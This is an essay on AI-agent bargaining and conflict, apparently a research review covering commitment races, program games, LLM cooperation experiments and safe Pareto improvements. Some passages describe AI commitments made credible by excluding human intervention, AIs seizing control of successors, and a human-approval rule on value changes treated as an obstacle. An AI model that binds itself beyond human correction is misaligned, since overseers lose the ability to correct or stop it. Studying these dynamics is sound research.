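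Language models can already read such programs fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, answered correctly 84% of the time even when meaningless strings replaced all the names. Agents built on language models also wrote programs for each other to read, and some of these programs cooperated. But both players in the prisoner's dilemma prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so there is one obvious outcome to agree on, whereas A and B rank the divisions in their bargaining range in opposite orders.

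### Commitment races

If B learns that A has irrevocably committed to demanding 0.65, B's best reply is to accept 0.35. If B commits first and A finds out, A's best reply is to accept 0.55. Each side therefore gains by committing before it learns the other's demand, provided the other side learns of the commitment in time. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that agents who care only about the consequences of their actions could get caught in such a race. They readily make threats they expect to work and give in to credible threats from others.

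A commitment works only on an agent that learns of it while that agent can still adapt. Committing earlier is therefore not always enough to win this race, since the other agent can protect itself by not finding out about the commitment. Kokotajlo compared the result to the centipede game. The agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little earlier, when it knows less.

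An agent that commits early may also commit to something foolish. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AGIs each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but use different formulas to decide which demands are fair. When they meet years later, each regards the other as a bully. Human leaders can rarely bind themselves so firmly, whereas an AI system might do it by changing its own code.

Even a short delay in communication can let both sides commit to incompatible demands. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives an example in which two AIs each build a successor that must demand 60% of some resource. Each AI can verify what the other has done only after a delay, so both may lock in their demands before either learns that they conflict.

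Human oversight could interrupt such a sequence, but it would also weaken the commitments. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that some commitments may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand more decisions to AI agents. It adds that in a network of many agents, commitments triggered by a few could set off others and do far more damage.

### Why an agent might refuse to look

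DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining includes both programs and the race to commit. In the first phase, each agent can make commitments, gather information about the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. It can commit in stages, for example by first handing its remaining decisions to a successor. The second phase begins when each agent knows which program the other has chosen. The programs then make their demands, and if these are incompatible, each agent does what its program prescribes, which may be to fight.

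DiGiovanni assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that neither side has private information about its strength or costs. These assumptions rule out Fearon's two main explanations for war. DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents commit simultaneously, follow any particular decision theory, or have accurate beliefs about each other.

To explain why such agents could fail to reach a deal, DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”* examines three ways B might try to make sure its demands fit A's.

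B could read A's program before choosing its own, but A's program may be able to detect this. B would probably read it in order to adapt to it, so A has reason to demand more if B has read it. Suppose B expects A's program to demand 0.65 in that case. Reading the program then gives B a certain 0.35. If B instead insists on 0.45 without reading it, B gets 0.45 if A gives way and 0.3 if they fight. Insisting is better for B if it thinks the chance that A will give way is more than one in three.

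B could instead choose its program without looking at A's, but have the program back down if their demands clash. The program might first ask for 0.45, then settle for 0.35 if the alternative is war. But A can write a program that demands 0.65 from any program that backs down, and B would end up with 0.35 again. An agent that expects this and is willing to risk war may prefer a program that never backs down.

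The third possibility requires no reading. If A and B make decisions in the same way, each might treat its own choice as settling the other's, and so choose a moderate demand, expecting the other to do the same. DiGiovanni objects that two agents can share a decision theory without sharing a decision procedure, the whole process that takes them from evidence to a choice of program. They may model the dispute differently, notice different evidence about each other, or take different shortcuts when the full calculation is too hard. Two updateless agents with different initial beliefs can therefore choose incompatible policies.

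DiGiovanni concludes that nothing guarantees compatible demands, but does not conclude that war is likely. The first step seems weaker than the others, because A can lose by penalising B for looking. If the penalty keeps B from looking, B may insist on 0.45 while A insists on 0.65, and A gets a war instead of a concession. A might do better to commit publicly to making the same demand whether or not B looks. For this to work, B has to verify what A would have demanded in a situation that did not arise, which is harder than checking what A demands now.

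The argument leaves little reason to expect either of the usual equilibria. Subgame perfection fails because programs can carry out threats that their owners would rather abandon. Nash equilibrium requires the agents to have correct expectations of each other, or to be lucky, yet each may prefer to commit before it has enough information to form correct expectations. DiGiovanni says he knows of no standard defence of Nash equilibrium that accounts for this incentive.

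Even if it were common knowledge that both sides are rational, neither could work out which minimum the other would choose, because both minimums in the table are rational for some beliefs about the other side. DiGiovanni quotes the economist David Pearce, who made a similar point in 1984. A player can work out the other's choice by imagining itself in the other's place only if the other has a single rational choice.

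Even if both sides played a Nash equilibrium, they could still fight. In one equilibrium of the game in the table, each side chooses its higher minimum half the time, and they fight a quarter of the time.

### Learning, similarity and fairness

Some theorists expect rational agents to learn to predict each other. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that rational players of a repeated game will come to play a Nash equilibrium under certain conditions, and Kang's theorem about AI agents belongs to the same tradition. DiGiovanni replies that an agent's past behaviour may not show what it will do in the current dispute. The agent may have revised its beliefs since then, or it may have acted when less was at stake or when some authority could enforce agreements.

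This reply is convincing for a first major crisis. In Payne's simulations, GPT-5.2's past restraint misled some of its opponents. The reply is weaker for agents that have settled many similar disputes with each other. Predictions also don't have to be very accurate to prevent a war. In the table, the two sides fight only if both insist, so one side can prevent a war by not insisting when it realises that the other probably will.

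Similarity offers another route to peace. Suppose B thinks there is a probability b that A will make the same kind of choice as B, high or low. If A would otherwise choose its lower minimum, insisting on 0.45 is worth 0.45 − 0.15b to B, and insisting on 0.35 is worth 0.4. The lower minimum is better if b is above one third. If A would otherwise choose its higher minimum, the lower one is better for B at any b above zero. So if both sides reason this way and each puts b above one third, they settle at 0.6 and 0.4. (A causal decision theorist would ignore the correlation.)

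Some language models reason like this. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other agent's decision-making was to theirs, from 0% to 100%. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. Six models never cooperated at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 Mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at the highest scores. Some of its answers at those scores included the argument that two identical reasoners would both see that defecting is the dominant choice.

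These differences support DiGiovanni's point that agents can agree they are similar and still draw opposite conclusions from that similarity. He expects rational agents to fall into several clusters, and thinks agents can accurately predict each other by looking at themselves only if they are in the same cluster.

The models were also poor judges of similarity. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated when told that the similarity score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. When models rated their similarity to each other after reading answers and explanations, they gave high scores even on a difficult exam where their answers often differed. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that overrates its similarity to the other can be exploited. In the bargaining table, the same mistake would make an agent more willing to accept the lower minimum, which prevents war but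 may leave that agent with a poor deal.

Kundu and colleagues also tested Chicken, which is closer to the clash between A and B. Most of the models gave way about 90% of the time without a similarity score, and almost any score made them give way more often. Only at 0% did some give way less often, reasoning that a completely different opponent would not make the same choice. But in this game a model lost 1 point by giving way to an opponent that drove straight, and 10 points in a crash. In the table, A's payoff from war is only 0.05 lower than from giving way, so a model would have much less reason for caution there.

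Copies of one model have the best chance of coordinating. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models and a group of people to name things like a letter or a city. When they rewarded matching answers, copies of the same model matched 72% of the time and people 31%. When they rewarded different answers, copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. Different models matched less often than copies in both cases. Two copies might therefore be good at finding the same compromise, but worse at working out which of them should give way when there is none. Unlike A and B, however, the players in this experiment had no conflict over which answer to match on.

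A fair division might be an obvious compromise even for agents that have little else in common. Thomas Schelling called such a solution a focal point, which people choose because they expect others to choose it too. Fair demands are also safer than greedy ones, because more opponents will accept them. Bargaining experiments are encouraging, since language models divided gains more evenly than the equilibrium prediction. DiGiovanni accepts that focal points are worth studying because they are one source of agents' beliefs about each other.

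However, there may be more than one fair division. In the standard example, A gets 0.6 whether the two sides divide the good in proportion to their chances of winning or share equally what they save by not fighting. But if war costs B 0.2 instead of 0.1, the first rule still gives A 0.6, while the second gives A 0.65. If each side insists on the rule that favours it, they fight over a difference of 0.05.

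Giving in with some probability helps only partly. To keep A from gaining by demanding 0.65 instead of 0.6, B has to refuse slightly more than a third of the time. The two sides would then go to war in that share of such disputes, although both were trying to be fair.

A final objection is that, in practice, people and other agents behave roughly as equilibrium models predict. DiGiovanni replies that people often depart from equilibrium even in games much simpler than a choice among conditional commitments. The experiments with the centipede game and alternating offers support this.

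Together, the replies show that two capable agents could fight because their policies are incompatible, but not how often this would happen. That depends on beliefs that DiGiovanni himself considers hard to determine. Copies of one model that know they are copies seem much less likely to clash than agents from rival developers, but a crisis is more likely to arise between rivals.

### Making clashes less costly

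If agents cannot be sure of making compatible demands, they might still agree to make conflict less destructive. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they started with, and it does not require them to agree on what is fair. The basic idea is to reduce the damage from conflict while making the same demands they would have made without that reduction.

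One version is a renegotiation program. It makes its usual demands, but if these clash with the demands of another renegotiation program, it proposes a less harmful outcome, which takes effect if the other program proposes the same one. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, one AI demands 50% of the say over a successor's values and another demands 80%. The second would set off a doomsday device without renegotiation. If both renegotiate, they still try to take over, but neither uses such a device.

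Another version is a surrogate goal, an additional goal that a developer gives an AI and that matters to nobody else. The AI responds to threats against this goal exactly as it would to threats against what its developer values. An opponent then has reason to threaten the surrogate goal instead, and carrying out that threat does little real harm.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) gives conditions under which each agent would want to use a form of renegotiation that guarantees each side at least what it would get by conceding to the other's demands. In the first example, A would get at least 0.55 and B at least 0.35, compared with 0.5 and 0.3 from war.

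However, this protection can encourage larger demands. Suppose A and B would get exactly 0.55 and 0.35 after a clash. A then loses nothing by insisting on 0.65 if B also insists, and gains 0.05 if B does not. B has the same incentive to insist on 0.45. They would clash every time and lose 0.1 between them, when more moderate demands would have given them 0.6 and 0.4. An agent may therefore agree to renegotiate only if it is confident that the other side won't raise its demands in response.

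The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that an early decision could rule them out. For example, a developer might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war then left no human able to approve the change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal.

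## How each way of reasoning changes the forecast of war

In the earlier example of shifting power, backward induction leads to war. Other ways of reasoning can prevent that war, but some lead to wars that backward inductors would have avoided. The calculations below use invented numbers, so they show how the forecast can change but not how likely each outcome is.

In the two-period example, the good is worth 1 in each period, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and A's chance of winning rises from 0.3 in the first period to 0.8 in the second. Fighting at once is worth 0.5 to A and 1.3 to B. Waiting is worth at most 1.1 to B, because B can get at most 1 in the first period and would accept 0.1 in the second.

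### Looking only at the present

Suppose B is a shallow reasoner that considers only the first period. B values fighting at 0.6, which is a 0.7 chance of a good worth 1, minus the 0.1 it would lose by fighting. A offers B 0.6, and B accepts. In the second period B gets 0.1. There is no war, but B ends up with a total of 0.7, little more than half of the 1.3 it could have expected from fighting, and A gets 1.3.

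This peace depends entirely on B's lack of foresight. A would make the same offer even if it, like B, considered only the first period, but if B looked ahead, it would attack whatever A offered. A developer who improved B's foresight would therefore cause a war, and B would be better off.

Shallow reasoning doesn't always favour peace, because an agent can be shallow in more than one way. B might assume that today's division will continue tomorrow. It would then want 0.65 in each period to match the 1.3 from war. Or B might count both periods of the good when it values winning a war, but only today's share when it values a settlement. No offer could then satisfy B, since today's share is at most 1, which is less than 1.3.

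That last kind of B would end up at war even if power were not shifting. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning in both periods, so that fighting at once is worth 0.9 to each. Backward inductors settle, with B getting 0.5 in the first period and 0.4 in the second. If B ignores the 0.4 it would get later, it demands 0.9 in the first period. Accepting that demand would leave A with only 0.7 in total, so A prefers to fight for 0.9.

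To exploit a shallow opponent, an agent therefore has to know what the opponent counts when it judges a position. *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) studies a fully rational player facing one that looks a fixed number of moves ahead and scores the positions it finds there by a rule. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead* (2017) drops the assumption that the rational player knows this rule exactly, which it calls quite unrealistic. A may not know B's rule exactly either. If A offers 0.6 to a B that wants 0.65, it gets a war worth 0.5 instead of the peace worth 1.25 that it would get by offering 0.65. A should offer the extra 0.05 if it thinks there is more than a one in sixteen chance that B wants 0.65 and would not accept 0.6.

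### A promise about the second period

Now suppose B looks ahead, but A chooses policies and keeps its promises even when it would gain by breaking them. A gives B 0.8 now and promises 0.5 later. B gets 1.3, as much as it would from war, and A gets 0.7 instead of 0.5. Keeping the promise leaves A with 0.4 less in the second period than it could have had, because B would have accepted 0.1 by then. But B forgoes war in the first period only because it expects A to keep the promise.

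B may doubt the promise. Let d be the probability, in B's view, that A will break it and leave B with 0.1. If A gives B the whole good now and promises 0.5 later, B expects

1 + 0.5(1 − d) + 0.1d = 1.5 − 0.4d.

This is at least 1.3 only if d is at most 0.5. Promising more would not help, because an A that meant to keep a larger promise would get less than the 0.5 it could get from war.

Even when B's doubts are small enough to allow peace, they leave an honest A worse off. A does best to give B as much as possible now, since B has no reason to doubt what it already holds. The table shows the smallest promise B would accept on top of the whole good in the first period, and what A would then get.

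| B's doubt (d) | Share promised for later | A's total if it keeps the promise | A's total if it breaks the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

A gains even more from making the promise if it intends to break it than if it intends to keep it. A will make the promise in either case, so B learns nothing about A's intentions from hearing it and has to judge A on other evidence.

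B could instead adopt a policy of refusing any share below 0.3 in the second period, a threat it would not carry out if it reasoned by backward induction. If A believes the threat, B gets 1.3 in total. If A doesn't, it demands 0.9 and they fight, which is worth 0.1 to B and brings its total to 1.1. If A believes the threat with probability q, waiting is worth 1.1 + 0.2q to B, which is less than 1.3 unless q is exactly 1.

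A's promise can therefore work despite considerable doubt, but B's threat works only if there is no doubt about it. If the shift in power is smaller, the threat can also work despite some doubt. For example, if A's chance of winning rises only to 0.7, B can insist on 0.4 later, and a q of one half is enough to keep the peace.

### When the two sides reason differently

Now suppose A does not know how B reasons. A can guarantee peace and get 0.7 by binding itself to a promise, but it thinks there is a probability s that B is shallow and would accept 0.6 without one. Offering 0.6 without a promise gets A 1.3 if B is shallow, but leads to a war worth 0.5 to A if B looks ahead. The expected value of this gamble is 0.5 + 0.8s, so A should take it if s is above one quarter. If s is 0.3, A expects 0.74 from the gamble and goes to war 70% of the time, although it could have guaranteed peace.

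People take gambles of this kind. In *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices* (Rampal 2020), two players took turns removing one, two or three items from an imaginary box of nine, and whoever took the last item lost. The second player can always win by making each pair of moves add up to four. But a win was worth 500 points to the first player and only 200 to the second, and a loss was worth 50 to either. Before each game, both players said which position they wanted, and the experimenter followed one of their choices at random. Asking to go first is worthwhile if the opponent's chance of making a mistake is at least one third.

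In their first round, 78.4% of players asked to go first. After 12 rounds of practice against each other, only 2.7% did. These experienced players then met newcomers, and were significantly more likely to ask to go first when told that their opponent was new to the game. They won every time a newcomer's mistake gave them the chance, so they weren't being generous. In a second experiment, players learned only whether their opponent had just beaten a computer in a similar game, and they gambled more often against opponents who had lost.

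The gamble of going first worked only briefly. In the first two rounds against newcomers, experienced players averaged 216 points by going first and 194 by going second. After that, they earned more by going second, because the newcomers had learned. An agent that relies on a rival's lack of foresight runs a similar risk whenever the rival's developer releases a new version.

B can also misjudge whether A will keep its promise. Suppose A is a policy chooser that would keep it, but B is a backward inductor that cannot tell. B puts d, the chance that A breaks the promise, at 0.6 because most agents it has dealt with would break theirs. B attacks, so A gains nothing from its honesty. Now suppose B puts d at 0.2, but A is an ordinary backward inductor. A can give B 0.88 now, promise it 0.5 later, and then take 0.9 for itself. They stay at peace, but B ends up with 0.98 instead of the 1.3 it expected.

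### A new kind of private information

Private information in crisis bargaining models is usually about a side's strength or its costs of war, but private information about how a side reasons can have the same effect. In the earlier example, A could safely demand 0.7 or risk demanding 0.9, which B would refuse if its cost of war was low. Suppose instead that both sides know B's cost is high, so B would be better off accepting 0.1 than fighting, but A thinks there is a 40% chance that B has a policy of refusing any demand above 0.7.

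A's calculation is the same as before. Demanding 0.9 is worth 0.74 on average, so A takes the risk and they go to war 40% of the time, even though nobody is uncertain about either side's strength or costs. A's choice doesn't depend on whether B refuses because fighting would be better for it or because its policy is to refuse.

*Limited Foresight Equilibrium* (Rampal 2022) models a related kind of uncertainty, in which players can see different numbers of stages ahead and do not know how far their opponents can see. The model fitted the results of the box-of-items experiments better than level-k reasoning did.

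A can't learn how B reasons by asking, any more than it could learn B's costs that way. Reading an agent's written reasoning may not reveal it either. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), two language models classified the explanations that AI players gave for their moves in a repeated game. The two classifiers disagreed in 424 cases, mainly over whether a player had modelled its opponent, because one required an explicit hypothesis about the opponent's strategy and the other did not.

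Proof would be more useful than talk. If B would in fact refuse large demands, it gains by proving this, because A then demands 0.7. If proof is easy and B offers none, A can conclude that B would give in. Clifton notes that when agents can verifiably disclose what they know, this reasoning can sometimes lead all of them to do so. An agent might still hold back if the same inspection would expose a weakness. It could then agree to disclose only if the other side first committed to a particular settlement. Agents that can set this condition always have an efficient equilibrium available.

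Such proof may be impossible to get for complex agents. Clifton suggests that the only way to learn how willing they are to fight may be to run expensive simulations of what they would do. Sobotka and colleagues were able to read models' estimates of their opponents from the models' internal activity, but they used open models, and a rival in a crisis would have little reason to grant that much access.

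Learning about the other side does not always bring peace either. Powell points out that models of private information usually assume the two sides would settle if they knew everything about each other. That assumption fails if there is an underlying commitment problem. Suppose B starts with d at 0.3, and A is going to break its promise. If B discovers this before the first period ends, it attacks, so more accurate knowledge of how A reasons causes the war.

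### Which predictions survive

The forecast that a moderate shift in power leads to war is wrong if the declining side is shallow in the first way or trusts the rising side enough. The same is true of a very large shift. If A's later chance of winning were 0.9 instead of 0.8, B's threats could no longer guarantee peace, but a shallow B would still accept 0.6 now, and a trusted promise of 0.5 would still prevent war.

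First-strike advantages are more dangerous for shallow agents than for trustworthy ones. A shallow agent can see the advantage of striking first without looking ahead, so its lack of foresight does not protect it. Powell argues that even when such an advantage exists, there are agreements both sides prefer to fighting, but that these agreements fail because neither side can commit to them. Two agents that could verify each other's policy of not striking first could keep such an agreement, because neither would expect a surprise attack.

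A forecast of war based on uncertainty about strength depends on when each side decides whether to settle. Under such uncertainty, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace if the costs of war are low enough, but this result assumes that each side decides after it knows its own strength. In the earlier case, A's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and only B knows which. A strong B gets 0.7 from war and a weak B gets 0.1. If A makes a single demand, it does best to demand 0.9. A weak B accepts and a strong B fights, so B gets 0.4 on average.

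An updateless B would choose its policy as though it didn't yet know its strength, so it could insist on 0.6 whether it turns out to be strong or weak. An A that predicts this expects only 0.4 from war, so it can do no better than concede. B then averages 0.6 and there is no war, although a strong B gets less than it could have won by fighting. If A fails to predict the policy, they may go to war whether B is strong or weak, which is worse than before.

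Shallow reasoning would also remove a cause of war that doesn't depend on shifting power. Powell describes states that fight because the long-term cost of arming to deter an attack exceeds the expected cost of trying to eliminate the threat. Suppose deterrence costs a state 0.05 per period and a war to end the threat would cost it 0.3. War would cost less if the threat would otherwise last more than six periods. A state that counts only the next two periods would compare 0.1 with 0.3 and keep paying for deterrence.

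Predictions of peace that assume backward induction can also be wrong. Backward inductors settle immediately when power is stable and both sides know everything relevant, but one kind of shallow B fights in that case, and so do two policy choosers whose demands clash. Whether the assumption overstates or understates the risk of war depends on the cause of the dispute and on which side reasons differently, so a forecaster who doubts the assumption cannot correct for it by simply raising or lowering every estimate.

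### Behaving as if

An agent might also behave like a backward inductor without reasoning like one. In the two-period example, let p1 be A's chance of winning in the first period and p2 its chance in the second. Waiting is worth 1.9 − p2 to B if it gets the whole good now, while fighting at once is worth 1.9 − 2p1. B should therefore attack exactly when p2 is more than twice p1. An agent that had learned to attack any rival whose chance of winning was about to more than double would make the right decision every time, without thinking about what A would demand later.

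The economist Milton Friedman defended unrealistic assumptions on grounds like these in 1953. Picchio's *When the "Realism of Assumptions" Mattered* recounts Friedman's argument that we can predict an expert billiard player's shots by supposing that she knows the relevant mathematics and can do the calculations instantly. We could likewise predict where leaves grow on a tree by supposing that each leaf works out how to get the most sunlight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Economics*, Friedman thought that economists should judge a theory only by its predictions about the things they want to explain, such as prices, so it did not matter if surveys showed that managers were not trying to maximise profits.

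By this standard, crisis bargaining models would be judged only by how well they predict when AI agents fight. Experiments showing that language models make little use of their lookahead would not count against the bargaining models.

But nobody has been able to establish that success. Picchio cites the philosopher Alexander Rosenberg's complaint that Friedman took the predictive success of economic theory for granted when its critics doubted it. The billiard player is a convincing example because we know that she makes most of her shots. AI agents have no comparable record in real crises, and the simulated crises are too few and too different from the models to substitute for such a record.

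Even a good record would leave some reason to examine how the agents reason. Hausman (2012), in *Why Look Under the Hood?*, challenges Friedman's argument by comparing a theory to a used car. A buyer wants a car that drives well, and a road test is useful evidence of that, but inspecting the engine may also help predict how the car will perform later. There has been no such test for AI agents in a crisis, so evidence about their reasoning matters more.

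Picchio's main example is Friedman's later work. In the 1960s many economists relied on the Phillips curve, a correlation between higher inflation and lower unemployment that had held up well. Friedman warned in 1968 that governments could not use it to keep unemployment down for long, because inflation raised employment only while workers overestimated what their wages would buy, and they would eventually notice. In the 1970s inflation and unemployment were both high. Friedman had foreseen the failure by asking what people believed, which his 1953 essay had given economists little reason to do.

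The rule of attacking when A's chance of winning is about to more than double could fail in the same way. Suppose this chance rises from 0.3 to 0.5 in the second period and stays there for an added third period. Fighting at once is now worth 2 to B, and waiting is worth at most 1.9. A backward inductor attacks, but an agent following the rule waits, because A's chance has not doubled. The rule also fails if A becomes able to bind itself to a promise. A backward inductor would then accept a good enough promise, but an agent following the rule would still attack whenever A's chance was about to more than double.

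A defender of the "as if" approach can reply that agents trained on many kinds of dispute would learn better rules than this one. They might, and a broad enough rule would be hard to distinguish from backward induction. But evidence that they had learned such a rule would have to come from disputes unlike those in training, and from close decisions as well as easy ones. An overall success rate can hide mistakes on close decisions, as it would have for the game show contestants studied by Klein Teeselink and colleagues. Researchers could test an AI agent by changing the number of periods, or whether promises are binding, and checking whether its choices change where backward induction predicts they would.
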